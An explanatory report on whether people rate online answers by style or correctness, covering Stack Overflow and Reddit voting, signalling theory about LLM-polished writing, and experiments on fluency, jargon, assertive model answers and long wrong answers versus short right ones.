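# Whether people rate answers by writing style or by correctness, and what votes on machine-generated answers show

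## How answers are rated online, and the claims to be tested

On a question-and-answer site, people post questions and answers, and readers vote on them. The votes help decide which answer later visitors see first. Stack Overflow, which launched in 2008, is the best-known such site among programmers. Reddit, a far larger collection of discussion forums on many subjects, also uses votes.

Since late 2022, language models have written many of the answers that people read and rate. A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It answers a question by producing one piece after another. The companies that build these models usually train them further on people's judgements of which answers are better. A *generated answer* is one written by a language model, whoever posts it.

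Nobody checks most online answers before they appear, so much of the checking happens afterwards, through ratings. It has never been clear how much those ratings depend on an answer's correctness and how much on its writing style. The question became pressing when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot that could write fluent text on almost any topic. Stack Overflow banned generated answers in December 2022, within a week of the release.

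### Votes, acceptance and reputation

Stack Overflow readers can vote an answer up or down, and the site displays its *vote score*, which is upvotes minus downvotes. An answer with ten upvotes and no downvotes has a score of 10. An answer with sixty upvotes and fifty downvotes has the same score, even though its readers disagreed about it.

The person who asked the question can also mark one answer as having solved the problem, which makes it the *accepted answer*. Until 2021, Stack Overflow put the accepted answer at the top of the page whatever its score. Answers now appear in order of score by default. Other sites in the same network, Stack Exchange, chose whether to make this change. The mathematics and physics sites made it, while Code Review and Super User kept the accepted answer at the top.

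Voters and askers disagree often enough that Stack Overflow has a badge for it. The Populist badge goes to whoever wrote the highest-scoring answer to a question, if it has more than double the score of an accepted answer that scores above 10 (Stack Overflow, 2026). Twenty-one people earned the badge in February 2026. Some of these answers take a different approach to the problem, and others replace an outdated solution. In either case, the accepted answer may have worked well for the asker at the time.

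Votes also change the author's points, which the site calls reputation. In Joel on Software's *A Dusting of Gamification* (2018), the co-founder Joel Spolsky explained that an upvote on an answer earns its author 10 points, while a downvote takes 2 from the author and 1 from the voter. He said the small penalty was meant less to punish the author than to "show other people that your answer was wrong". The voter's one-point loss was meant to prevent abuse, but it also means that readers lose a point for downvoting an answer and not for upvoting one.

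An upvote on a question also earns ten points, up from five before the change announced in Stack Overflow's *We're Rewarding the Question Askers* (2019). Stack Overflow's *Reputation and voting*, a help page for the version of the software that companies use internally, lists 15 points for an accepted answer and a cap of 200 points a day from votes. The asker's acceptance is therefore worth one and a half upvotes. Microsoft's *Reputation points* lists 75 points for acceptance and 5 for an upvote on the company's own question-and-answer site, so acceptance there is worth fifteen upvotes.

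Reputation on the site brings privileges and status, which Jiang (2025) treats as separate motives for answering. To study them, Jiang ran a field experiment with 12,182 people on one of the largest question-and-answer platforms. The treatment was a single anonymous upvote. If points motivate people, votes influence what authors write as well as how readers sort answers, because authors who want points have a reason to write what voters reward.

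Reddit's points came first, and Stack Overflow copied the idea. Android Authority's *Reddit karma explained* describes these points, called karma, as an overall account score based on other users' reactions to a person's posts and comments. Reddit calculates the score with its own formula rather than a plain count, according to Search Engine Journal. Karma has also served as an entry requirement, which kept out many genuine newcomers along with spammers. In August 2026, Begeek's *Reddit change les règles* reported that Reddit wanted to rely on karma less. Reddit has no built-in equivalent of the accepted answer, so often the only sign that a fix worked is a grateful reply further down the thread.

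### Who does the rating

Askers can try an answer on their own problem, so acceptance is the closest thing Stack Overflow has to a test. But it reflects only one person's trial on one machine, and that person didn't know the answer when they asked. Some askers accept the first answer that seems to work, and others never come back.

Passers-by mostly arrive later, often from a search engine. Some have the same problem and try the fix before they vote, while others vote for an answer that merely looks convincing. For most of the site's history, many of them could not vote. A user needed 15 points of reputation to vote up but 125 to vote down, according to Stack Overflow (2025), which announced "free votes" to involve new users sooner.

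Experts can often spot a mistake without running anything. Jon Skeet, one of the site's most prolific answerers, described his own voting habits in *Reasons for voting on questions and answers* (2009). He hoped that visitors would learn to expect the best answers at the top, and called this "a reasonable rule of thumb" that does not always work. He said he generally voted a question up if it was well written and the problem was common enough to help others. He was talking about questions, where good writing is much of the point, but his remark does show an expert voting partly on the writing and seeing nothing wrong with it.

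All these votes count the same, so nobody can tell from a score of 40 how many voters ran the code and how many liked the explanation.

The number of new questions on Stack Overflow has also fallen, from 207,000 in March 2014 to 1,304 in July 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet 虎嗅网 in *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026). The company disputes that the site is dying. It conceded that 64% of respondents to its 2026 survey visit less often for simple questions, but added that developers also come to check generated answers they got elsewhere, in a statement reproduced in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). So the large collections of votes date mainly from when the site had a different population, who came to find an answer and did not already have one from a chatbot.

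### Pairwise votes

Chatbot rankings rely on another kind of rating, the *pairwise vote*, in which a voter sees two answers side by side and picks the better one. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known site of this kind, a visitor types any question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor picks a winner, "tie" or "both are bad". In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) preferred comparisons to marks out of ten because it is hard to get a large crowd to use the same grading scale.

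A Stack Overflow voter can see an answer's current score, its author's reputation and its place on the page. A blind pairwise voter sees none of these, so the vote is a cleaner record of how one person reacted to the text. But the voter is usually the asker, and nobody else can correct a bad choice later. The vote is also credited to the model that wrote the answer, so it doesn't warn other readers about a particular mistake. And because an answer only has to beat its rival, one of two wrong answers can still win.

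### Style and correctness

Suppose someone asks how to remove the duplicates from a list in the programming language Python while keeping the remaining items in their original order. One person replies with a single line and no comment:

`list(dict.fromkeys(items))`

Another reply restates the problem, offers `list(set(items))` under a neat heading, and says in bullet points that a set holds each value only once, that the method is fast, and that a set keeps its items in the order they were added. It ends by inviting further questions.

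The one-line answer correctly returns 3, 1, 2 for the list 3, 1, 3, 2. The polished answer is wrong because a Python set doesn't guarantee order, so the same list will typically come back as 1, 2, 3. A hurried reader could easily miss this error. Someone who tests the polished answer on the list 1, 1, 2, 3 will typically get the correct result, 1, 2, 3, and may upvote it.

*Style* is how an answer is written, rather than what it claims. It includes length, formatting, tone, confidence, grammar and order. *Correctness* is whether the answer's claims are true, or whether its code or advice works. In the example, the heading, bullets and friendly close are style, while the false claim that sets keep their order is content.

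An answer's correctness can change over time while its text and votes stay the same. Python did not guarantee that dictionaries keep their order until version 3.7, released in 2018, so the one-line answer that relies on this order was unreliable before then and is sound now. Some questions have no correct answer, so votes on the replies cannot measure accuracy. Stack Overflow used to close these questions, but since February 2026 it has let all users ask for opinions and recommendations.

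Completeness and clarity are harder to classify as style or correctness. Suppose whoever wrote the one-line answer adds two sentences, saying that it relies on Python 3.7 or later and that it fails on a list whose items are lists. The answer is now longer, and length is part of style, but it also contains two more true and useful statements. A voter who prefers the longer version has not been misled by its style.

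Clear writing can be useful even when it adds no new claims. A beginner who cannot tell where a correct line of code goes cannot use it, and a good layout saves the reader time. An explanation also gives readers something to check. Anyone who knows Python can object to the polished answer's statement that sets preserve order, whereas a bare line of wrong code contains no such statement. To show that people are making a mistake when they prefer longer or clearer answers, researchers would also have to show that the preference survives when the extra text is useless or false.

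### Four claims

Discussions of votes and style tend to run together four claims that need different evidence:

- Style claim: when two answers are equally correct, style changes their ratings.
- Correctness claim: when two answers have the same style, the correct one gets better ratings.
- Reversal claim: raters prefer polished wrong answers to plain right ones.
- Ranking claim: vote totals put answers in order of accuracy.

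Stack Overflow makes a version of the ranking claim in *Why is voting important*, another help page for the internal product, which says that voting helps identify inaccurate content. This is weaker than a promise that votes put answers in perfect order, but sorting answers by score makes sense only if something like it is roughly true.

An example with invented numbers shows how the style claim differs from the reversal claim. Suppose raters give a wrong, plainly written answer 4 points out of 10 on average, and polish and correctness each add a fixed amount.

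| Answer | Polish adds 1, correctness adds 3 | Polish adds 3, correctness adds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and wrong | 4 | 4 |
| Polished and wrong | 5 | 7 |
| Plain and right | 7 | 5 |
| Polished and right | 8 | 8 |

The style claim and the correctness claim are true in both columns, but the polished wrong answer beats the plain right one only where polish adds 3. Showing that style matters, or that correctness matters, is therefore not enough to test the reversal claim, which depends on which effect is larger.

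Whether a polished wrong answer outscores a plain correct one can depend on who is rating. Suppose passers-by give 3 points for polish and none for correctness, which they cannot detect, while experts give 1 for polish and 6 for correctness. If half the raters are passers-by and half are experts, polish adds 2 points on average and correctness adds 3, so the plain correct answer wins. If three quarters are passers-by, polish adds 2.5 and correctness 1.5, so the polished wrong answer wins, even though no individual has changed their mind. A result from paid volunteers in a laboratory may therefore not hold on a site full of specialists, and vice versa.

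To test the style claim, a researcher needs to show the same content in two styles to randomly assigned readers. Live sites rarely have such matched pairs. Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, reasoned in a similar way about other influences on votes, asking what would happen if "identical" content came from authors with different reputations, started with different early votes, or appeared at different places on the page. The same thought experiment applies to style, but style is harder to isolate because a rewrite that changes an answer's length often changes its content too.

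To test the correctness claim, researchers need to do the opposite, keeping the style fixed and introducing an error. They also need to judge correctness independently of the ratings, such as by running the code or asking specialists who have not seen the votes. The choice of error matters because raters who catch a misspelt command may miss a false statement about ordering.

The direct test of the reversal claim is to show raters a polished wrong answer and a plain right one, and count how many choose each. Suppose 40 of 100 raters choose the wrong answer. Most chose correctly, so the claim fails as a statement about the typical rater, though 40 people still end up with broken code. Style may not be the reason they chose it. If 80 of the 100 guessed, about 40 would pick the wrong answer regardless of its formatting. To measure the effect of polish, the researcher also has to see how similar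 raters choose when both answers are plain. The result also depends on how polished and how plain the two answers are, since almost anyone will reject a right answer that they cannot read.

None of these experiments can establish the ranking claim, which concerns vote totals on real sites. Testing it requires a representative sample of answers from those sites, each graded for accuracy by someone who cannot see the votes. Researchers can then count how often the higher-scoring of two answers to the same question is the more accurate. Comparing answers to different questions would be misleading, because a wrong answer to a popular question can easily outscore a right answer to an obscure one if more people saw it.

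Researchers and companies have often assumed that votes measure quality. Dev and colleagues note that the sum of votes commonly serves as the "gold standard", although the author's reputation, earlier votes and position on the page all affect it. They also cite a finding by Glenski and colleagues that most Reddit users do not read the articles they vote on. Glenski's group later collected independent preferences for 400 pairs of images and found that Reddit scores predicted them poorly. Voting on a link differs from voting on an answer whose text is on the page, and pictures are neither true nor false. Still, if vote totals can fail to reflect even what people like, they can't be assumed to reflect accuracy.

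The ranking claim can hold even if voters judge by style alone. If the people who write well on a site are mostly the people who know the subject, votes for style would still push the right answers to the top.

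## Theory: why readers use style as a sign of correctness, and how generated text weakens the sign

A reader who cannot check an answer can still see whether its author wrote it carefully. Someone who explains a fix in clear, ordered steps has probably thought the problem through, because people who don't understand a problem usually struggle to explain it.

Readers may take good writing as a sign of correctness without deciding to. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* describes the most common psychological explanation of why repeated statements seem truer, which is that people have learned that statements they take in easily tend to be true. People could keep this habit even after the conditions that made it useful have changed.

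### A worked example

Bayes' rule is a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence. In an invented example, a site has 100 answers, of which 70 are right. Authors have polished 70% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, which makes 49 polished right answers and 6 polished wrong ones. A polished answer is therefore right in 49 of 55 cases, or about 89% of the time. Of the 45 plain answers, 21 are right, or about 47%.

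Now suppose the writers use a language model, and 95% of the right answers and 95% of the wrong ones end up polished. Of the 100 answers, 95 are then polished, and 66.5 of those are right. That is 70%, the same estimate a reader would make without looking at the style.

In this example, no author has become less accurate. The site still has 70 right answers in every 100, and more of them are polished. But a voter who upvotes every polished answer now upvotes 28.5 wrong answers for every 100 posted, instead of 6.

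The problem is easier to see if the same calculation is done in odds. Before a reader considers style, the odds that an answer is right are 7 to 3. Polish is 3.5 times as common among right answers as among wrong ones (70% against 20%), so the odds for a polished answer are 3.5 times higher, or 49 to 6. Once polish is equally common in both groups, the multiplier is 1 and the odds stay at 7 to 3. This is true whether both rates are 95% or 40%, so style can stop being informative even while answers still vary a good deal in polish.

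The change can also be partial. In this table, 70% of answers are right in every row, and the middle row is an equal mix of the two cases.

| Invented case | Polished answers that are right | Plain answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| People write every answer unaided | 89% | 47% |
| A model polishes half the answers | 77% | 49% |
| A model polishes every answer | 70% | 70% |

In the mixed case, plain style is still a sign that an answer is wrong, because nine in ten plain answers come from people writing as they did before. Polish is now a much weaker sign that an answer is correct.

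### Why polish used to be informative

Economists would call a polished answer a costly signal, a term that goes back to Michael Spence's 1973 work on job markets. Anyone could send the signal, but only some people find it worth the effort. Suppose a clear explanation takes ten minutes for someone who knows the subject and two hours for someone who has to learn it first. If each would spend up to half an hour for the votes it might win, only the first person will write it. When a model can write the explanation in ten seconds, both will post one.

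Readers can use good style as a sign of correctness because it takes more effort for writers who don't know the subject than for those who do. If a site charged everyone the same fee to answer, readers would learn little from the fee about who knew the subject.

Authors seem to use their writing to show what they know. In a scenario experiment with 440 participants, *Unraveling the Impact* found that contributors did more to signal their knowledge when a site restricted generated answers.

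Writing and knowledge are even more closely linked on a site about the English language, because good English is part of the subject. In December 2022, the moderators of English Language & Usage, a Stack Exchange site, wrote on its discussion board that people expect someone fluent in English to answer many questions about it correctly, "but AI breaks this pattern" (ELU mod team, 2022). They described generated answers as "stunningly coherent" and often wrong. The post gives the moderators' reasoning but no count of answers, so it is evidence of how experienced users saw the problem, not of its size.

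One user replied that voters on the site already rewarded posts "because of style and not because of evidence or reasoning", including posts by people with high reputations. If that user was right, wrong answers were often well written long before chatbots, so generated text weakened style as a sign of correctness less than the worked example implies.

### Evidence that the link has weakened

The worked example depends on what share of right answers and what share of wrong answers are polished. Some of the best data on how language models have changed such shares come from scientific manuscripts and job applications, where other people later judge the work behind the writing.

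In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 2.1 million preprints, papers posted online before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from three archives, one mainly for the physical sciences and computing, one for biology, and one for the social sciences. To identify papers written with a language model's help, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023. They compared the wording of the two versions and looked for the same differences in later abstracts.

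They then found that, among papers posted since 2023, more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference when the paper had no traces of a model, but with a lower chance when it had them. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference.

Readers also had more papers to sort. After authors first showed signs of using a model, their output rose by 36% in the physical-science and computing archive, 53% in the biology archive and 60% in the social-science archive, compared with similar authors who showed no such signs.

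Complexity is an odd measure of good writing, though. The score combines sentence length with syllables per word, so a text with a high score is harder to read. It reflects how learned the writing sounds more than how clear it is. Publication is also an imperfect measure of merit, because reviewers can be wrong, and some may have marked papers down for sounding machine-made.

The worked example doesn't fully explain the reversal. If models simply polished every paper, the link between style and merit would disappear, but here it turned negative. Perhaps researchers with weak results use models most. Kusumegi and colleagues say they cannot establish cause because authors chose whether to use a model and the detection method makes mistakes. Their reviewers were experts who had read the papers, and they gave lower scores to the more complex model-assisted ones. People casually voting on an answer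 may be more easily impressed by such writing than these reviewers were.

Job applications allow a more direct comparison because researchers can observe the same market before and after ChatGPT. Galdin and Silbert (*Making Talk Cheap*, 2025) studied Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024.

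A language model scored the proposals from 0 to 18. Five of the nine criteria concern whether the applicant has read and understood the particular job, and these count double. The other four cover relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. A proposal that nearly copies another by the same worker gets zero on the five job-specific criteria.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
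|---|---|---|
| Average proposal score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Price cut with the same effect on hiring as a one-standard-deviation better score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star job for each extra point | +1.7 percentage points | None detectable |

The bottom row matters most for the theory. Among hired workers, a better proposal predicted better work before ChatGPT but not afterwards. The later estimate is precise enough to rule out a link as strong as the old one, although it comes from only 1,659 hired workers, and employers' ratings of finished jobs reflect more than skill.

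Proposal scores varied more than before, which fits the worked example's point that style can vary without being informative. Time spent on an application still predicted a five-star job about as well as it used to, so careful workers were still better workers, but employers could no longer identify them by reading their proposals. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower on average.

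This result carries over only partly to votes on answers. Galdin and Silbert found that even before ChatGPT, employers paid for signs of attention to their particular job but put no detectable value on the other four criteria. Those included clean English and a professional tone, which are much closer to the style that readers see on question-and-answer sites. *Labor market signals* (2026) similarly found that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not get applicants more interviews, because the gains were mostly in the standard passages that recruiters care about least. On Stack Overflow, the closest equivalent to attention to a particular job may be an answer that addresses the asker's own code and error message, which a model can also write in seconds.

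Galdin and Silbert also fitted a model to data from before ChatGPT and used it to simulate hiring if written proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures don't measure how hiring changed after ChatGPT's release.

### What readers can use instead

When writing stops being informative, readers can look for something harder to fake. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) reports that employers did this on the same site after it gave workers on some paid plans an AI letter-writing tool in April 2023. The study examined 5.8 million applications over eight months and measured how closely the words of each letter matched the job description.

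After the tool arrived, the link between a closely matched letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52%, while the link between a worker's reputation score and a reply strengthened by 22%. Overall rates of interviewing, hiring and job completion did not visibly change, but who got the work could still have changed.

Even among applications that did not use the tool, the link between matching and replies fell by 36%. Employers could not see who had used it, so they discounted good letters in general, including those that people had written themselves. A careful author on a question-and-answer site could face the same suspicion.

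When readers can't rely on style, reputation helps them less on Stack Overflow than on Freelancer.com. A freelancer earns it from employers who have received the finished work, while an answerer earns most of it from readers' votes. If those readers vote for style, someone who posts polished generated answers can earn a reputation too. The moderators of Stack Exchange's English Language & Usage site complained that people could get credit for answers on subjects they knew nothing about.

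### When style could become informative again

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) works out when language models make writing less informative and when they don't. In the paper's model, the quality of a written pitch is the sum of the writer's effort, expertise, boost from AI and luck. The reader wants to know the writer's expertise but sees only the total.

Once writers have chosen their best strategy, they all put in the same effort, so effort adds nothing to the variation between pitches. The share of the variation in expertise that a reader can infer from the pitch is (V + C)² ÷ (V × T), where V is the variance of expertise, C is the covariance between expertise and the AI boost, and T is the total variance of the pitches. As an illustration, Cowgill and colleagues set the variances of expertise and luck to 1 and that of the boost to 2. Without AI, the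 share is one half. If the boost is unrelated to expertise, it acts as extra noise and the share falls to a quarter. If experts gain much more than others, with a covariance of 1, the share rises to two thirds. At a covariance of about 0.62, the share is the same as without AI.

If every writer's style improved by exactly the same amount, readers in this model would lose nothing, because they could expect more polish from everyone. This adjustment isn't possible in the worked example, where "polished" is the highest level of style.

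Cowgill and colleagues also ran an experiment in 2023 in which 343 people wrote pitches both in a field they knew and in one they didn't. They wrote each pitch unaided and could then rework it with ChatGPT, and 801 people with experience of the field guessed which writers were experts. The evaluators' errors were 4 to 9% higher for the ChatGPT versions, which is a small effect (an average squared error of 0.31 against 0.30). On average they gave writers a 45% chance of being experts with or without ChatGPT, but they were worse at telling who the experts were when reading the ChatGPT versions. Every ChatGPT pitch was also a second draft, so revision itself may explain some of the difference.

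Access to ChatGPT made the guesses more accurate for writers from countries where English is not a main language. The researchers suggest that people who know a trade also know its English terms, and can steer the tool better than a beginner can. On a question-and-answer site, such people may have written many of the right but plain answers. If models polished 95% of the right answers and still only 20% of the wrong ones, a polished answer would be right 92% of the time and a plain one 13%, which would make style a better guide than it was before chatbots.

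Style could also recover as a sign of correctness if generated answers became more accurate than human ones, which is a serious possibility now that models are far better than those of 2023. In another version of the invented site, models write half the answers, and people write the other half as they did at the start. Of the models' answers, 95% are right and 95% are polished, with polish equally common among the right and the wrong. A polished answer on the site is then right about 93% of the time and a plain one about 52%. Readers would have good reason to trust a polished answer because a model probably wrote it, even though polish would no longer be a sign that the author had taken care.

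For this to work, the generated answers people actually post have to be more accurate, including those from old or cheap models and those to questions that leave out a crucial detail. A high average on easy questions would not be enough if the errors were concentrated in hard questions, where readers most need help.

People would also have to keep writing plainly. Once they run their own drafts through a model, polish no longer separates human answers from generated ones. If 95% of the human answers in the example were polished too, polished and plain answers would both be right 82.5% of the time. If models wrote every answer, 95 in 100 would be right, but readers could not use polish to find the other five.

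## Controlled experiments that change the style and keep the content

Psychologists were testing the same content in different styles decades before chatbots existed. They mostly asked readers what they believed, how satisfied they were or how clever the author seemed. These responses aren't votes, but any of them could influence how a reader votes.

### Text that is easy to read

Some experiments change only how the text looks. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz asked 229 undergraduates to judge whether 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" were true. Some statements appeared on a white screen in clearly visible blue or red, and others in fainter colours such as yellow or light blue. The students called more statements true when the colour was easy to read.

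Legibility had a small effect, at 0.13 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely judgements spread around their average). By comparison, repeating a statement makes it seem truer by about 0.49 standard deviations, according to Dechêne and colleagues' 2010 meta-analysis of 70 studies. Legibility is also only a small part of how an online answer is written. The experiment is good evidence that ease of reading can affect belief, but it didn't measure how much an answer gains from being well organised.

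People can unlearn the habit of trusting what is easy to read. In one of three experiments in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, participants judged easily read statements less likely to be true after a training phase in which such statements tended to be false. In another, participants who had been trained with colour contrast, which made statements easier or harder to read, also judged statements they had seen before less likely to be true. Readers of generated answers might likewise learn to distrust polished writing if they kept finding polished answers to be wrong. But participants learned from the training which kind of statement tended to be false, whereas someone who reads an answer online and never checks it doesn't find out whether it was right.

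### Long words

*Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2006) reports a poll of 110 Stanford undergraduates, of whom 86.4% admitted to having complicated an essay's language to make it sound more valid or intelligent. The paper's five experiments suggest that this usually has the opposite effect.

In the first experiment, he took extracts from application essays for graduate study in English and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. The second used two published translations of the same paragraph by René Descartes. In the third, he replaced the long words in a sociology abstract with short ones. The last two changed only how the words looked on paper.

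| What differed | Readers | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length in application essays | 71 | 0.67 | −2.1 |
| Translation, with Descartes named as author | 39 in both Descartes rows | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Translation, with no author named | | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Word length in a sociology abstract | 85 | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Font | 51 | 4.50 | 4.04 |
| Normal or faint, streaky printing | 27 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

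The first row shows how strongly readers favored admitting the applicant, on a scale from −7 to 7. The other rows show how intelligent they thought the author was, on a scale from 1 to 7.

Only the faint printing improved readers' opinion of the author. Oppenheimer argues that readers could see the printer was low on toner, tried to allow for how hard the text was to read, and overcorrected. The cause of the difficulty is less obvious with a strange font or a needlessly long word, so readers held the difficulty against the author.

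These results fit the theory that readers reward text they can take in easily, and they count against the idea that ornate prose always impresses. A typical chatbot answer, with its short paragraphs and headings, is meant to be easy to take in. In the Descartes experiment, naming him as the author raised the rating of the author's intelligence by 1.6 to 1.8 points, about twice as much as the simpler translation did.

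The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the change had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. The paper reports a p-value below 0.05 for the application essays, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.09. The font result is below 0.05 only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. Oppenheimer also warned that his readers were well-educated students, and that experts might find jargon easy to read and see a writer who doesn't use it as an outsider. None of the texts was right or wrong in a way that readers could check, so the experiments can't compare the effects of style and correctness.

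### Content that only sounds like an explanation

In 1973, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly tested whether delivery could make up for a lack of content. They hired a professional actor, introduced him to an audience of educators as an expert called "Dr. Fox", and had him give a lively talk with little meaning. The audience mostly rated it favourably. The hypothesis, as Knight (1977) describes it in *The Dr. Fox Effect*, was that experienced students could feel satisfied that they had learned something even from meaningless or contradictory material. The study shows that an empty talk can please people, but because no audience heard a meaningful lecture delivered in the same way, it leaves open whether they would have liked one much better.

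Weisberg and colleagues made that comparison in writing in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008). Their readers saw descriptions of 18 findings from psychology, each with an explanation. A good explanation gave a reason for the finding, and a bad one merely restated it. For example, one finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that they have trouble switching their point of view, and the bad one was that they make more mistakes when judging what others know. Readers could spot the difference without looking anything up. Half of the explanations also mentioned brain scans or brain regions in a way that explained nothing.

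The readers were 81 novices, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 neuroscience experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations. Irrelevant neuroscience raised the novices' and students' ratings of the bad explanations. It did not raise the experts' ratings of the bad explanations, and it lowered their ratings of the good ones.

*Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test online with 430 people, from school leavers to neuroscience professors. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, a small gap given that the bad ones explained nothing. Adding irrelevant neuroscience again raised ratings most among the least expert readers.

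On the scale of the statistical model that Väth and colleagues fitted, a real explanation gained 0.70 over a circular one. The coefficients imply that irrelevant neuroscience also added about 0.70 for a reader whose highest qualification was a high school diploma, but took away about 0.53 for lecturers and professors of neuroscience. These figures depend on the model's assumption that the effect changes by the same amount from each level of expertise to the next.

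Väth and colleagues found that expertise made readers less susceptible to the neuroscience, but found no reliable evidence that it made them better at telling real explanations from circular ones. Some senior academics gave circular explanations two or three points out of three. Expert voters may therefore upvote an answer that explains nothing, even if jargon rarely impresses them.

The same paper shows how unreliable small samples can be. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 students in Göttingen each rated one explanation of the same finding in class. They rated the good explanation higher without neuroscience (0.83 on a scale from −2 to 2) than with it (0.28), while adding neuroscience to the bad explanation made almost no difference. Results varied widely between each year's classes, and a stable pattern emerged only after about 400 students. By comparison, Weisberg's student group had 22 people,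 and Oppenheimer's toner experiment had 27.

Bennett and McLaughlin (2024) pooled 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants and found that irrelevant neuroscience had a mild effect on ordinary readers. The effect was stronger when the same person saw material both with and without the neuroscience, and when people rated their satisfaction rather than judging how convincing a text was or giving a jury's verdict.

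Pictures of brains have been less persuasive than words about brains. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) tried and failed to build on an earlier finding that a brain picture makes the text beside it more credible. They then ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 people, reported in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, and found that the picture made little or no difference.

Mentioning the brain isn't purely a change in style either, since it adds a claim and makes the text longer. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) found in a study of 322 people that longer explanations were generally more satisfying. According to Väth and colleagues, other experiments have found that length alone doesn't explain the appeal of neuroscience.

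### Confident wording and missed errors

Experiments with generated answers are closer to online voting, because the texts answer requests and can contain factual mistakes. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound cautious or assertive, or to use simple or complex language. Paid crowd workers then marked the errors in each answer, and the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves.

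| Instruction to the model | Answers the crowd marked as factually wrong | Answers the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers were the most accurate of the three kinds by the crowd's marks but the least accurate by the researchers' count. The crowd found errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious answers, but at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate in assertive ones.

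The crowd workers' instructions told them to check facts using Google or Wikipedia, but they had little reason to spend long on it. They earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, in which they had to look for seven kinds of error. At the typical hourly pay of a little over £13, that comes to less than three minutes a pair.

The instructions changed what the answers claimed as well as how they sounded, so this was not a strict test of one text in two styles. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. The comparison with the researchers' count matters for these reasons, but each of the researchers' percentages rests on at most about 60 answers, and the researchers knew what they were testing for. They also left out answers that the raters had marked as refusals, which were much more common under the cautious instruction.

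Complex language had much less effect on how many errors the crowd noticed. The crowd marked 5.1% of the simply worded answers and 4.4% of the complex ones as factually wrong, while the researchers found errors in 25.0% and 18.6%, so the complex answers were, if anything, more accurate. Raters also tended to give higher overall scores to answers that other people had judged complex (a correlation of 0.53, where 1 is a perfect match) or assertive (0.68). These results are compatible with Oppenheimer's, because he made his texts harder to read without adding anything, whereas a model told to write like an expert may supply better content.

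Hosking and colleagues also compared the effects of different errors on overall scores. One group of crowd workers marked errors in 900 answers, and another scored the answers from 1 to 5. A refusal to answer lowered the score most, and a factual error lowered it much less. Some of that difference probably comes from how the errors were measured. Refusals are easy to see, but if the first group missed most factual errors, as crowd workers did in the later experiment, many answers marked as having no factual error were wrong too. In that case, the true penalty for a known factual error could be larger.

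### Long wrong answers against short right ones

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, came closest to testing whether people prefer polished wrong answers to plain right ones. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, varying the length (about 50 or 100 words), the factual errors and the quality of the English, and edited the results by hand where necessary. The major errors were obvious. For example, one answer on coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

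Raters compared answers in pairs and could declare a tie. The crowd raters were 377 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. A second group was made up of 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. They were not specialists in the subjects of the questions, although Wu and Aji call them experts.

The results are Elo ratings, which come from chess. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. Here, every kind of answer started at 1,000. A kind rated 100 points above another should score about 64% against it, with a tie counting as half a win.

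| Kind of answer | Crowd workers | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Long and correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| Short and correct | 970 | 1029 |
| Long, with several major errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Short, with several major errors | 937 | 832 |

The crowd rated the long answers with major errors 55 points above the short correct ones, which predicts a score of about 58% for the wrong answer. The graduates rated the short correct answers 137 points higher, which predicts a score of about 31% for the wrong answer.

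Averaged over the four rows, extra length added a similar amount to both groups' ratings, about 105 points for the crowd and 97 for the graduates. Having no major errors added about 50 points for the crowd and 234 for the graduates. The reversal came from how little the crowd noticed or cared about the errors.

The crowd marked answers down about as much for bad English as for factual errors. It gave long answers with grammatical mistakes but no factual errors a score of 1015, slightly below long answers with major factual errors. The graduates gave the ungrammatical answers 1108 and the factually wrong ones 892.

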